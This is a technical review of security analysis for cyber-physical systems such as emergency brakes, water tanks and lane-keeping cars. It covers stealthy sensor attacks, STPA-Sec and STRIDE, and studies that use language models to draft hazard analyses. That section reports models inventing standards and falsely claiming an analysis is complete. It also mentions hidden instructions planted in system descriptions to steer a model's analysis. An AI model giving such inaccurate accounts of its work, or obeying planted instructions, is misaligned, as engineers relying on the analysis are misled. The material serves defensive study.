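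The covert attack is the most demanding in the attack space, requiring a complete model of the system and access to both commands and feedback. The adversary adds false commands, calculates their effect on the readings, and subtracts that effect from the feedback. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* that, with perfect knowledge, the attack is provably undetectable. This holds only for a detector that relies on the falsified signals, so a sensor the adversary cannot access could still reveal the attack.

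### Four attacks on four water tanks

Teixeira and colleagues tested the four attacks in the table on a laboratory plant. Two pumps fill four tanks, and the upper two drain into the lower two. Sensors measure the levels of the lower tanks and send them over a wireless network to a remote computer, which controls the pumps. The system is unsafe if a tank empties or overflows.

| Attack | Start | Physical result | Alarm |
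|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service: each reading from either sensor has a 90% chance of being lost | 100 s | No significant change | None |
| Replay of one sensor's readings while somebody drains an upper tank through a tap | 90 s (tap opened at 100 s) | Tank emptied | None |
| Zero-dynamics attack on both pumps | 30 s | Upper tank empty at 55 s | Only after the tank was empty |
| Bias on one pump and one sensor | 70 s | Upper tank overflowed at 225 s | None |

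The denial of service did no harm because the plant was running at constant levels, so an old reading was still nearly correct. In the braking example, the error in an old reading grows by 2 m at every step, and three missing readings in a row would use up the 5 m reserve. An analyst who finds an attack harmless in one plant therefore cannot assume it would be harmless in another, or even in the same plant when the level is changing.

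The bias attack worked like the slow radar drift. The adversary increased the false values gradually enough to keep the residual within its limits, then removed the false values once the tank had overflowed. By 350 s the plant was back to normal. In the replay attack, the false readings continued for 100 s after the tap was closed, so the levels could recover before the true readings returned.

All three successful attacks damaged an upper tank, whose level no sensor measured. An analyst would find this gap without any equations by comparing the losses with the feedback in the control structure. The equations can then be used to calculate how quickly an attack can exploit the gap and how large the residual becomes.

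The researchers chose the alarm threshold for illustration, so the results don't show how often detectors in working plants would miss such attacks. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems (2025)* reports a simulation of the same kind of plant in which changing the controller's internal form made a false level reading disturb one pump's command much less and the other's slightly more. A control structure would not show this difference because it would represent both forms as the same single box.

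### Hidden attacks built from recordings

*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) describes a dangerous hidden attack built without detailed design data, so such attacks may be less rare than the attack space suggests. The target is a simulated car that stays in its lane by using a sensor to measure its sideways distance from the centre. The adversary sits between the sensor and the steering controller, on a network that doesn't authenticate messages.

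The adversary records normal traffic, then fits a formula that predicts the next reading from the last 40 readings, steering commands and turning rates. During the attack, the adversary sends the predicted value plus an error that grows slowly to a fixed size. Because the false readings change plausibly, the car's software incorporates the error into its position estimate. The controller then steers to correct a deviation that doesn't exist, which moves the car out of its lane.

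Seven monitors watched for attacks, each set to raise a false alarm on 1% of normal samples. Half the lane is 0.9 m wide:

| Attack | Greatest deviation | Time outside the lane | Highest alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from recordings | 1.25 m | 9.21 s | 2.4% |
| Built with full design data | 1.25 m | 9.20 s | 2.2% |
| Replay | 23.17 m | 6.36 s | 79.2% |
| Denial of service | 1.02 m | 1.02 s | 100% |

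The design data gave the adversary almost no advantage. Only one monitor, a simple check for missing messages, detected the denial of service. None of the five learned detectors caught it, because they had no data to examine.

The attack may be easier to notice from the number of alarms than from the percentages. The simulation takes 1,000 samples a second, so over the 9.6 s of the attack, a normal alarm rate of 1% gives about 96 alarms and a rate of 2.4% gives about 230. A monitor that counted alarms over ten seconds might notice the difference, although false alarms often come in bursts, which makes such counts less reliable. The car was also light, travelled at only 20 km/h, and had no second measurement of its lane position.

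Even so, the result affects how analysts rate attacks. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, includes a method for scoring the effort an attack requires. By ud din and Ahmed's scoring, an attack that needs no design data takes 8 points of effort instead of 21, which raises its feasibility from low to high. The standard's risk value also doesn't depend on whether an attack is detected, so the hidden attack receives the same maximum value as four crude ones that the monitors catch. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems (2026)* extends the approach to sensors whose readings depend on the state in more complicated ways. Its method also needs only recordings, and searches for the largest estimation error an attack can cause while keeping the residual within the detector's limit.

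### Simulating the whole vehicle

Three matrices cannot describe a car that recognises pedestrians with a neural network, so researchers simulate it instead. Shimizu and colleagues built an early example, an emergency-brake simulator, in 2021. Their 102 attack scenarios did not specify details such as a radar jammer's position and strength, so they supplied these by placing an attack in one of 278 traffic situations that follow Japanese and European crash-test programmes.

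In the case of the hidden pedestrian, the simulated car crashed more often when the jammer was closer or stronger. This shows only that the effect has the right direction, although the paper presents it as proof that the simulation is valid. A road test would have to show whether the jammer power at which the simulated car starts to crash is realistic.

Later work includes the driver and the car's other safety functions. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) connected OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program with more than 10,000 users, to a driving simulator. Once the vehicle ahead was less than 80 m away, they changed the network's estimate of that distance by 10 m or more. They set up the emergency brake in three ways: switched off, using the same falsified distance, or using an independent sensor.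 They concluded that the independent sensor was critical. Ordinary safety functions and an attentive driver might also prevent more accidents than some defences based on machine learning.

Their emergency brake uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. It applies 90% of its force when this time, in seconds, falls below the car's speed in m/s divided by 3.8. At 20 m/s the limit is 5.3 s, so the car in the braking example would start to brake 105 m from the obstacle. Even if the radar over-reported the gap by 30 m, the car would have 75 m left, more than twice what it needs. Braking this early leaves room for large range errors but makes needless braking more likely. It doesn't help if the software fails to detect the vehicle ahead, as OpenPilot often did at close range.

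Safety functions can also obstruct one another. OpenPilot's interface to the car blocks any command to brake harder than 3.5 m/s², but the car in the braking example needs at least 6.7 m/s². Chen and colleagues therefore gave the emergency brake priority over this check.

The researchers inserted the wrong distances directly into the network's output rather than simulating the patches, so the simulation shows what a given misreading does to the car but not whether an attacker can cause it. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles (2025)* argues for this approach because different attacks produce similar errors, such as false, missing or misplaced objects. Inserting these errors between perception and planning therefore covers many attacks without a detailed model of each sensor. The hazard analysis by Procter and colleagues likewise considers effects before causes.

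Other simulators model false messages between vehicles. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, send them over a simulated wireless network to programs that can change a vehicle's movement, which affects the messages the vehicle sends next. All nine groups of attacks led these programs to make requests that the researchers could trace to the attacked messages. This establishes the path from message to vehicle, but not how often a collision would follow. Lalos (2025), in *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, combines false messages with attacks on lidar and satellite positioning. The demonstration measured how much worse an object detector performed, but not whether the car would have braked.

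### Deciding which signals matter most

A large plant has more attack points than its operator can protect. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues review two ways of ranking them: by the greatest harm a hidden attack can cause, and by the number of signals an attacker has to change to stay hidden. In an electric motor, for example, speed and torque depend on each other, so an attacker who falsifies only the speed produces an impossible combination. In a standard test model of a power network, an attacker has to change two further actuators to hide an attack on one generator, but six to hide an attack on another. They consider the first attack more likely.

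That inference holds only if each additional signal takes the attacker more effort to change. This may be true for substations many kilometres apart. But in a car, one network can carry all the signals, and an intruder who controls it may be able to change six almost as easily as two. The analyst therefore needs to know which components perform which functions before using such a count.

The ranking also depends on how well the operator knows the plant. Suppose worn tyres reduce the car's braking to 7 m/s², which cuts its reserve to 1.4 m. A range error of 1.6 m builds up before the cumulative test raises an alarm, and that is now enough to cause a collision at about 1.5 m/s.

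In *Risk assessment and optimal allocation of security measures*, Anand, Teixeira and Ahlén (2022) deal with this uncertainty by calculating the worst harm a hidden attack could do in each of many plausible versions of the plant. They then look for the set of protected signals that, within a budget, most reduces the Value-at-Risk, which is the level of harm that only a small share of the versions exceed. By their formula, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence takes 1,060 versions. In their numerical example, the best set of signals to protect could differ from the set chosen using a single standard version of the plant.

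Such calculations become slow for large systems. According to the review by Anand and colleagues, the time the usual methods take grows at least with the cube of the number of state variables, so a plant with ten times as many variables takes at least a thousand times as long. A model of the Swedish power grid has about 3,100 state variables. Researchers therefore look for shortcuts. *Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems (2026)* uses centrality, a measure of how important a node's position in the network is.

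### Where the mathematics stops

Doubling the manipulation doubles the effect in a linear model, but real plants behave this way only within limits. A car already braking at its limit of 8 m/s² does not slow any faster when the command doubles, and a sliding tyre may grip less than a rolling one. In the water-tank experiment, the zero-dynamics attack became visible only when a tank was empty and a pump had reached its maximum, because the linear equations then no longer fitted the plant. Anand and colleagues found few methods for nonlinear plants, and most of those do not account for whether the attack stays hidden.

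Learned controllers fit the model even less well. A network that turns camera images into braking commands may not react at all to one small change in the image and may react strongly to another, so the analyst cannot scale up the result of a single test. Some operators use controllers derived from data because they have no model of the plant, so they lack the equations for predicting readings and calculating residuals. They can train a detector on past data instead, but according to the review, they may have no data they know to be free of attacks.

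The adversary's knowledge is harder still to establish. Most studies in the review assume that the adversary knows everything and that the operator also has an accurate model. Assuming an all-knowing adversary gives an upper limit on the harm, but that limit is hard to calculate if the operator's model is incomplete. *Security Metrics for Uncertain Interconnected Systems under Stealthy Data Injection Attacks (2025)* notes that the standard calculation works only if every matrix is known with certainty, and develops an alternative for systems with one uncertain part. For most of its methods, the review also assumes that the adversary attacks either the commands or the feedback, but an intruder on a shared vehicle network could change both.

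## Turning attack scenarios into security requirements and reviewing the analysis

Engineers need to turn each attack scenario into a security constraint, which is a requirement on the system's behaviour that blocks the attack or limits its effect. They must be able to build to this constraint and test it. *A Novel System-Theoretic Matrix-Based Approach to Analysing Safety and Security* (Liew, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, 2021) derives constraints by negating causes. If a controller gives a wrong command because it receives incorrect data, the constraint is that it must receive correct data. Constraints derived this way may need refining before engineers can test them. For an intruder who delays the emergency brake's command, negation gives "the hydraulic unit must receive the brake command on time", which can't be tested because it has no numerical time limit.

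The number comes from the 5 m that the car in the braking example has to spare at 20 m/s. A late command and a false range both use up this reserve, so the analyst has to divide it between them. Allowing a command delay of 0.1 s uses 2 m, and allowing a range error of 2 m brings the total to 4 m. If the analyst instead set each limit separately, at 0.25 s and 5 m, the car could meet both limits and still hit the obstacle at 8.9 m/s.

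### Two scenarios from loss to test

| | Attack on the command | Attack on the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Injury or death | Injury or death |
| Hazard | Too close ahead | Too close ahead |
| What goes wrong | The controller sends the right command, but it takes effect too late | The controller first commands braking when the gap is already under 29 m |
| Attack scenario | An intruder floods the vehicle network, and the command arrives 0.5 s late | A roadside transmitter makes the radar over-report the gap by 10 m |
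| Security constraint | The hydraulic unit must receive each brake command within 0.1 s | The gap that the controller uses must not exceed the true gap by more than 2 m |
| Design measure | A second line carries a copy of every brake command, and the unit obeys whichever copy arrives first | The controller uses the shorter of the radar's and the camera's distances |
| Test | Flood the network while the car approaches a dummy, and time each command | Send the radar false echoes that drift by 0.4 m per reading, and compare the stored gap with the measured one |

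Each test carries out the attack, because checking that the second line is installed would not show whether it is fast enough. Another test should combine the two attacks, because the two limits together leave only 1 m.

Using the shorter distance makes the car easier to trick into braking on a clear road. The engineers might accept this because being hit from behind is less severe than hitting a real obstacle, but they should record the decision under the hazard "too close behind", where a later reader will look for it.

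Numbering helps to keep such a trace intact. *STPA-Sec Analysis for DevSecOps Reference Design* (Feighery, Reule and colleagues, 2021) examines 67 commands in a process for producing secure software. The constraints for command 33, security monitoring, are numbered SC-33.1 to SC-33.10, so a reader can see which command each one belongs to. One requires the system to prevent tampering with the monitoring. Another limits the monitoring to a share of the system's resources but doesn't specify the share. The presentation leaves such values to future work, so the trace ends before anyone could write a test.

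*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) describes a similar gap in vehicle security. It reviews methods for threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the carmakers' standard procedure, and finds that they produce only goals, requirements or design patterns. The implementer then has to turn these into a rule configured at a particular place in the network. For the emergency brake, somebody would still have to specify which devices may send on the second line.

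Engineers often keep these records in Word or Excel, where links break easily. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, store them as program code instead. In the code, each hazard links to its losses, and a software component can link to the responsibility it fulfils. Engineers can also follow such links in the other direction. If a manager proposes removing the camera to save money, an engineer can trace the links from the camera to the false-range scenario and then to the injury.

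### Remedies and their limits

| Place in the loop | Remedy | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command path | Message authentication with serial numbers | Forged, altered and replayed commands | Delayed or blocked commands, or false ones from a compromised brake computer |
| Command path | A second line | Flooding or cutting one line | Interference at the hydraulic unit, where both lines end |
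| Actuator | Refusing workshop commands while the wheels turn | A maintenance tool that releases the brakes on the road | The same command when the wheel speeds falsely read zero |
| Sensor | A second sensor of another kind | A false signal that deceives one sensor | An attack that deceives both |
| Feedback path | Message authentication | False readings from an intruder on the network | False echoes, which the radar measures and reports correctly |
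| Controller | Signed updates | Changes made on the way to the car | Changes made before the supplier signs |

Redundancy fails if the two sensors share a weakness. *A Preliminary Design-Phase Security Methodology for Cyber–Physical Systems* (2019), a later paper from the research behind the Mission Aware drone studies, describes sensors as diverse when they come from different vendors and rely on different hardware. That may not be enough, because two vendors' radars both respond to the same false echo. A radar and a camera can also share a weakness if one program processes both signals or one network carries them. The table that maps functions to components helps identify these weaknesses, since any component that appears in both feedback paths is a possible shared weakness.

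A fallback state, which the system enters when its checks fail, can be the attacker's goal. If a driverless taxi stops whenever its sensors disagree, an extortionist can strand it by making them disagree. Slowing down may be a better response. At 10 m/s, the taxi needs only 8.25 m to stop, so with the same 34 m threshold it tolerates a range error of nearly 26 m instead of 5 m. The attacker can still slow the taxi, but can no longer strand it in a traffic lane this way.

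Another remedy is a control loop that does not depend on the compromised one. Khan (2019), in *Identification and Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities in Industrial Control Systems*, assumes the adversary is already inside the system. In a simple example, false feedback makes a sprinkler controller react too late to a fire. Khan then adds requirements for a fire extinguisher, its regular maintenance, and a management policy that enforces the maintenance.

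Khan also analysed a gas turbine at MIT's power plant and found two ways around its separate protection system. An adversary could reprogram the protection system with the wrong temperature limits, so that it does not cut off the fuel when the turbine overheats. Khan compares this with the Triton malware, disclosed in 2017, which attacked the safety controllers of a Saudi industrial plant but failed to cause the intended explosion. The adversary could also leave the protection system alone and reprogram the turbine's controller to open the gas valve after the flame has gone out. Gas would then build up and explode, because the protection system was not designed to prevent that state. A backup brake would therefore need its own sensor, software that cannot be changed over the vehicle network, and a trigger that covers the whole hazard.

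### When a security check delays the brake

Security checks add delay, and an urgent brake command can be delayed by at most 0.25 s. The two constraints above already use the equivalent of 0.2 s, which leaves 0.05 s for everything else. If authenticating a message takes 0.005 s, the car travels 10 cm further, which is acceptable. Waiting 0.1 s for another radar reading to confirm the obstacle adds 2 m to the distance travelled, and if an attacker has used up the other allowances, the car hits the obstacle at 4 m/s.

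The engineers can settle this conflict in several ways. They can run the check during the 0.2 s the brakes need to build up pressure. The hydraulic unit starts at once and cancels the command if the next reading does not confirm it. This avoids delaying a genuine command and limits the effect of a false one to brief, light braking at most. They can also raise the threshold from 34 m to 36 m, which allows another 0.1 s but makes needless braking more likely. A third option is to reserve slow checks for commands that can wait, such as releasing the brakes after the car has stopped.

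A check can also reject a genuine command, for example because interference has damaged the message. Each attempt takes 0.005 s, so the controller has time to resend the command. But an expired key would make every attempt fail, so the engineers have to decide beforehand whether the hydraulic unit should act on a brake command it cannot authenticate. If it does, an attacker who can disable the keys can also make the car brake, and if it doesn't, the same attacker can prevent the car from braking.

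Liew and colleagues worked through a conflict of this kind in a commercial system that controls large home batteries. Maintenance engineers needed the router's Wi-Fi to reach the equipment, but an intruder could break into the Wi-Fi and tamper with the unit that monitors the batteries. A table of measures against requirements showed that switching off the Wi-Fi would violate the engineers' requirement, while a stronger password would violate none. The researchers still switched off the Wi-Fi and dropped the requirement, because a password would only delay a determined intruder.

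### Ranking scenarios when nobody knows the likelihood

Engineers usually rank risks by multiplying the severity of an outcome by its probability. For attacks, the probability depends on people whose intentions and resources nobody knows. The vehicle standard ISO/SAE 21434 uses feasibility instead of probability but, according to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), does not prescribe how to rate it. One of the standard's example methods rates feasibility by adding up points for the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attack requires. The total does not indicate whether anyone will try the attack.

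*A Preliminary Design-Phase Security Methodology* ranks defences in a similar way, using a hypothetical weapon system called Silverfish. An operator in a nearby vehicle controls about 50 ground-based weapons that guard a restricted area. Military operators first list and rank the outcomes they want to avoid. Analysts then change a simulation of the system to see which changes produce those outcomes. A defence scores higher on impact if it addresses more outcomes or more important ones, and higher on likelihood if the attack it prevents requires only a few easy changes.

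The method produced seven possible defences, four of them rated high priority: checks on the system's parameters, varied routes for sending commands, two-factor authorisation of commands, and backup communications. Expert teams who studied the same system without the simulation reached broadly similar results but recommended a wider range of measures, such as separating the weapon-control software from the software that displays the surroundings. The simulation may have missed this measure because it left out much of the hardware.

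The paper argues that a qualitative ranking is "appropriate and honest" so early in a design. This is reasonable, but the number of changes in a simulation is only a rough guide to an attacker's effort. One change might take months of work on the real hardware, while a stolen password might allow ten changes.

Three scenarios for the driverless taxi show how such a ranking works:

| Scenario | Worst outcome | What the attacker has to do | Taxis affected |
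|---|---|---|---|
| False "stop" order from the fleet server | Failed trips, rear-end collisions | Break into one server | Hundreds at once |
| Flooded vehicle network | Collision with an obstacle | Get onto the car's network and wait for an obstacle | One, or more if the access is remote |
| Drifting radar range | Collision with an obstacle | Stand by the road and send a continuous false signal | Those that pass |

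The false order ranks first if the company counts affected taxis, and probably last if it counts only deaths. An analyst should therefore try several plausible rankings and begin with the defences that rank high in all of them. The ranking also has to change as the design does. Once the controller compares the radar with a camera, the roadside attacker has to deceive both, which makes the third scenario harder to carry out.

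### Checking the finished analysis

A reviewer who did not take part in the analysis can check several things without repeating it:

- The analyst has tested every command in the control structure against all four types of unsafe control action. Where a type does not apply, the table gives a reason instead of a blank.
- Every scenario names a point in the loop and a kind of interference. "A hacker disables the brakes" names neither.
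- Every constraint has a limit that someone can measure, a component that has to meet it, and a test. Words such as "adequate" and "timely" usually mean that the limit is missing.
- The analyst has written down the assumptions behind each limit, and someone is responsible for noticing when one of them stops being true.
- Someone has repeated the analysis since the last change to the design.

Assumptions need the closest review because they are easily mistaken for facts. The limits of 0.1 s and 2 m assume good tyres. Worn tyres cut the reserve to 1.4 m, so the car can meet both constraints and still crash. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a company that accepts a risk on the basis of an assumption records its reasoning as a "cybersecurity claim", which it can then monitor. To monitor the tyre assumption, the car could measure its deceleration at every hard stop. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier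 AI using STPA* (2025) gives a software example in which designers wrongly assume that an AI agent will use its files only for the task and not to store information about its own state.

Defences also change the design and can create new attack points. The second brake line, for example, adds a path on which an attacker could inject commands. Liew and colleagues therefore return to the first step after every change to the system's structure, using the earlier tables to find the parts that need revision.

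An analysis that passes every check may still be incomplete, because no rule generates all the situations that matter or all the ways of influencing a sensor. Two analysts working separately can estimate how many scenarios are missing. If one finds 40 scenarios and the other 30, with 20 in common, the first has found two thirds of the second's list. This suggests that the first analyst's 40 scenarios are also about two thirds of the total, which would be about 60, with 10 on neither list. The true total is probably higher, because analysts with the same training tend to overlook the same things.

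### How much work it takes

Published studies show how quickly the tables grow, though they rarely report working hours. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions, one of each of the four types per command, and 320 scenarios, four per unsafe control action. By these figures, the number of scenarios grows in proportion to the number of commands, at 16 per command, although they describe the growth as potentially exponential. At that rate, the 67 commands that Feighery and colleagues examined would give 1,072 scenarios. Feighery and colleagues adopted a streamlined method because their system was so extensive. Khan presented the analysis for one command of one controller and asked the audience to imagine repeating the work for the rest.

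*A Preliminary Design-Phase Security Methodology* reports that its simulation took far less labour than the expert meetings, but gives no hours for either. A company planning its first analysis would get a better estimate of the labour by timing its work on a single loop, such as the emergency brake, and multiplying by the number of commands.

### Language models as assistants

Large language models seem suited to the repetitive middle steps of the analysis. Raeisdanaei and colleagues leave the losses, hazards and control structure to people, and have the model draft unsafe control actions and scenarios for an engineer to accept or reject. The earlier evaluations they cite were discouraging, and in two of them at most about half of the models' output was correct.

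*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that controls the model more tightly. It creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, command and type, and the model has to fill each one or explain why it does not apply. However, the model also draws the control structure, so a controller it leaves out gets no entries.

The researchers tested five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The researchers did not establish how many of these were correct or important, so the longer list may not be better. When they repeated the runs with four of the models, the counts changed little. DeepSeek-V3 stopped mid-answer in eight cases, and the tool recorded each one as not applicable. The log shows what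 happened, but a reviewer who reads only the table might think somebody had examined those cases and ruled them out.

The tool also runs automatic checks for errors that language models commonly make, such as citing standards that don't exist, writing constraints too vague to test, and claiming that an analysis is complete. If a check fails, the tool will not produce a report for distribution unless an engineer gives a written reason. A separate test used 20 requests designed to provoke such errors. Adding 21 specific rules to the model's instructions raised its average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, whereas general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

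Results from several models are hard to compare. The tool at first reported total disagreement because the models gave the same controllers different names. Comparing the words instead of the labels helped, but still missed many matches that a comparison of meanings found. An early run had also suggested that stronger instructions made the model find more hazards of AI-assisted tools, but Tetteh and colleagues withdrew this finding after the effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment with fixed settings.

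Other results from 2026 also support keeping a person in charge. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested models on HAZOP, an older hazard analysis for process plants. Only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense, and the suggested safeguards were mostly procedures for people to follow. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) warns that models may invent signals the car does not have or ignore cause and effect. It proposes giving them an explicit chain of events to work from, which would also let software check time limits like the brake's 0.25 s.

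In *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges* (2026), five models used the same material to draft requirements for a cybersecurity training environment. The researchers then had to remove duplicates and split requirements that combined several concerns. *GARAGE* (2026) draws on 12,786 published vulnerabilities and uses models to work out how an attacker could combine known vulnerabilities in a car. It presents the result as support for a human analyst.

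Some of these figures may understate what current models can do, since all five models in the brake test date from 2024 or 2025. When Tetteh and colleagues had models analyse the tool itself, a pair that included the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found all eight safeguards they were looking for, while an older, weaker pair found three. Even with better models, an engineer who knows the car still needs to review the scenarios, because a plausible one may rely on a signal that the car does not have. An attacker could also steer the analysis away from a weakness by hiding instructions in the system description that the model reads, so Tetteh and colleagues treat that description as untrusted input.

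## Comparison with threat modelling of software components

Most companies search for attacks by threat modelling. They divide a system into software components and the data passed between them, then ask what an attacker could do to each part. Analysts commonly use the STRIDE categories or attack trees, and carmakers follow the risk assessment in ISO/SAE 21434. When analysts apply these techniques to the emergency brake, they find some of the attacks they would find by examining its control structure, miss others, and find a few that the control structure gives them no reason to look for.

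### STRIDE on a data-flow diagram

A data-flow diagram shows the programs that process data, the places that store it, the outside parties that supply or receive it, and the flows between them. For the brake, the programs run on the brake computer, the hydraulic unit and the gateway that links the vehicle network to the modem. The car stores the brake's settings and a log of hard stops. The radar, the camera, the workshop tool and the update server count as outside parties.

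The analyst checks this diagram for six kinds of threat, whose initials form the word STRIDE. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed the scheme in 1999, and Jawad, Jaskolka and colleagues (2025), in *STRIDESEA*, call it the most prominent of its kind in industry and research. Each threat violates a property that the designers want the system to have:

| Threat | Property it violates | Example in the braking system |
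|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Another device sends "brake" in the brake computer's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes the stored braking distance from 34 m to 24 m |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A mechanic changes a setting and later denies it, and no record proves otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone reads the log and learns where and how the owner drives |
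| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of messages holds up the brake command |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A flaw in the gateway's software lets an outsider send on the vehicle network |

Analysts can go through the diagram element by element or interaction by interaction. The first way is easier, but Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* that threats often arise between components. Analysts usually ask about all six threats for a program but only about tampering, disclosure and denial of service for a data flow, so three programs and seven flows give 39 questions. The work is easy to divide because each team can answer the questions about the component it builds.

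### Attack trees

An attack tree starts from something the attacker wants and breaks it down into the steps needed to get it. Some branches are alternatives (OR), while others have to succeed together (AND). Suppose the attacker wants to keep the car from braking in time, and the controller uses the shorter of the radar's and the camera's distances. With invented figures for the effort, the tree could contain these branches:

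| Route | Steps that must all succeed | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Hold up the command | Get onto the vehicle network (20 days), flood it (2 days) | 22 days |
| Falsify the distance | Deceive the radar (15 days), deceive the camera (10 days) | 25 days |

The shortest attack takes 22 days. If the engineers add a second brake line, so that flooding takes 12 days instead of 2, the first route takes 32 days. But the attacker can then switch to the sensors, so the second line makes the shortest attack only 3 days longer. In *Beyond 2014*, a survey of formal methods for attack trees, Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019) value them for this kind of calculation because it shows defenders which weaknesses to deal with first.

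A tree contains only the branches somebody thinks of. An analyst who considers disturbances one at a time has no reason to include the short delay and the slightly weakened braking, because they cause a collision only in combination.

### The carmakers' risk assessment

ISO/SAE 21434 sets out a sequence of steps and leaves companies free to choose the technique for each. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, work through the standard's own example. It is a headlamp that switches to low beam when a camera detects an approaching car:

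| Step | Lamp goes out | Automatic high beam fails |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Message that requests the light | Message about approaching cars |
| Property at stake | Integrity | Availability |
| Damage scenario | The car hits a narrow object, such as a tree, at night at medium speed | The lamp stays on low beam at night |
| Threat scenario | A spoofed signal turns the lamp off | A denial of service stops the message |
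| Attack path | Through Bluetooth to the navigation computer, then through the gateway to the lamp's switch | Through the driver's phone to an adapter in the diagnostic socket, then a flood of messages |
| Feasibility | Medium | Low |
| Impact | Severe | Moderate |
| Risk value, from 1 to 5 | 4 | 2 |

This assessment is closer to control-structure analysis than STRIDE is, because its damage scenario describes a situation ("at night at medium speed") as well as an outcome. But the analyst arrives at that scenario by asking what happens if a message loses one of its properties. An analyst who tested the command "switch to low beam" against the four types of unsafe control action would also consider a lamp that stays on high beam and dazzles an approaching driver. Neither of the two damage scenarios covers this case, although the same missing message could cause it if the lamp kept its last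 setting.

The ratings are also sensitive to how they are calculated. Marques and colleagues recalculated the two risks from CAPEC, a public catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns, and got 3 instead of 4 for the spoofed signal and the same 2 for the flood. They present this as support for their method, but their formula adds points for the skill an attack requires, so an attack that demands more skill counts as more feasible. Reversing those points raises the flood to 3 and leaves the spoofed signal at 3, so the two threats would rank equally, although the standard's example separates them clearly.

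### The same brake, analysed both ways

Analysing the control structure also finds the false sender, the altered braking distance and the flooded network from the STRIDE table. It misses the stolen log and the mechanic's denial, because neither affects braking. It only partly covers the flawed gateway, because the analyst assumes that an intruder has reached the vehicle network and works out what follows, whereas a STRIDE analyst has a reason to examine the gateway itself.

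Analysing the control structure reveals dangers that arise even when every message is genuine. Braking needlessly with another vehicle close behind is dangerous even if the right computer sends the command and nobody alters it. It is also dangerous for a driver to switch off the emergency brake after a dozen false alarms, although the driver is authorised to do so. Neither case fits a STRIDE category. A false radar echo fits one only if the analyst draws the road as an external entity that somebody could impersonate. An experienced analyst might do this, but the method does not prompt it.

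STRIDE covers delays as a form of denial of service, but it has the same entry for a harmless delay of 0.1 s and a delay of 0.5 s that causes a collision. Similarly, "tampering with the radar's reading" covers both making an obstacle seem farther away than it is and making the radar report one that isn't there, although a defence against one of these attacks can make the other easier.

| | Control-structure analysis | STRIDE | Attack tree | ISO/SAE 21434 |
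|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Losses | Components and data flows | An attacker's goal | Assets and their security properties |
| What the analyst examines | A command in a given context | An element or an interaction | A step towards the goal | A damage scenario and the paths to it |
| Timing | Tested for every command, with limits calculated from the controlled process | Delay counts as denial of service, without a limit | Included if somebody adds a branch | Included if the damage scenario mentions it |
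| Context | Part of every entry | Not required | Can appear as a condition in an AND branch | Part of the damage scenario |
| Result | Constraints on the system's behaviour | Threats to each component | Attack routes, which the analyst can compare by effort | Risk values and security goals |

Yu and colleagues (2021) argue that methods starting from threats work efficiently when a company has a database of known threats and experience with similar systems, but are less suitable for a new kind of system, for which neither exists. By that reasoning, STRIDE would be more useful to a carmaker designing its tenth emergency brake than to one designing its first driverless taxi.

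### Results from a boat, a ship and two car systems

The autonomous boat Revolt gives the clearest figures. Torkildson and colleagues analysed it with STPA-Sec, then applied five other techniques and counted the threats that each one added:

| Technique | Threats added | What they concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Data-flow diagram | 5 | Mostly missing encryption between components |
| Misuse cases, which describe how someone could abuse a function | 2 | Data flows and encryption |
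| Attack tree | 1 | Tampering with the Wi-Fi network |
| Business-process model | 1 | An operator who installs a keylogger and steals information about the boat's manoeuvres and cargo |
| Socio-technical modelling language, which represents the goals of the people and organisations involved | 0 | – |

The data-flow diagram was also easy to produce, because the researchers could convert each part of the control structure directly. The rows can't be added to get a total, because the two threats from the misuse cases may be among the five from the data-flow diagram. The counts also don't reflect severity, so a missing layer of encryption on a minor link counts as much as an attack that could sink the ship.

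The same study tested modelling the data flows before looking for unsafe control actions. In this order, the researchers drew more data flows, including a 4G mobile connection that plays no direct part in control. They then identified four further needs for encrypted communication, such as between the remote controller and the boat's computer. They conclude that starting with security reveals more safety risks, but they do not report how many unsafe control actions they found with each order. They had also analysed this boat before, so some of the improvement may come from knowing it better.

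*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, 2018) describes the earlier work, which also considered time. It compared STPA with STPA-Sec, FMVEA (which lists how components can fail or come under attack) and CHASSIS (which uses diagrams of normal use and misuse). FMVEA was potentially the quickest. The analysts used it first, when they knew the boat least, so practice does not explain its advantage.

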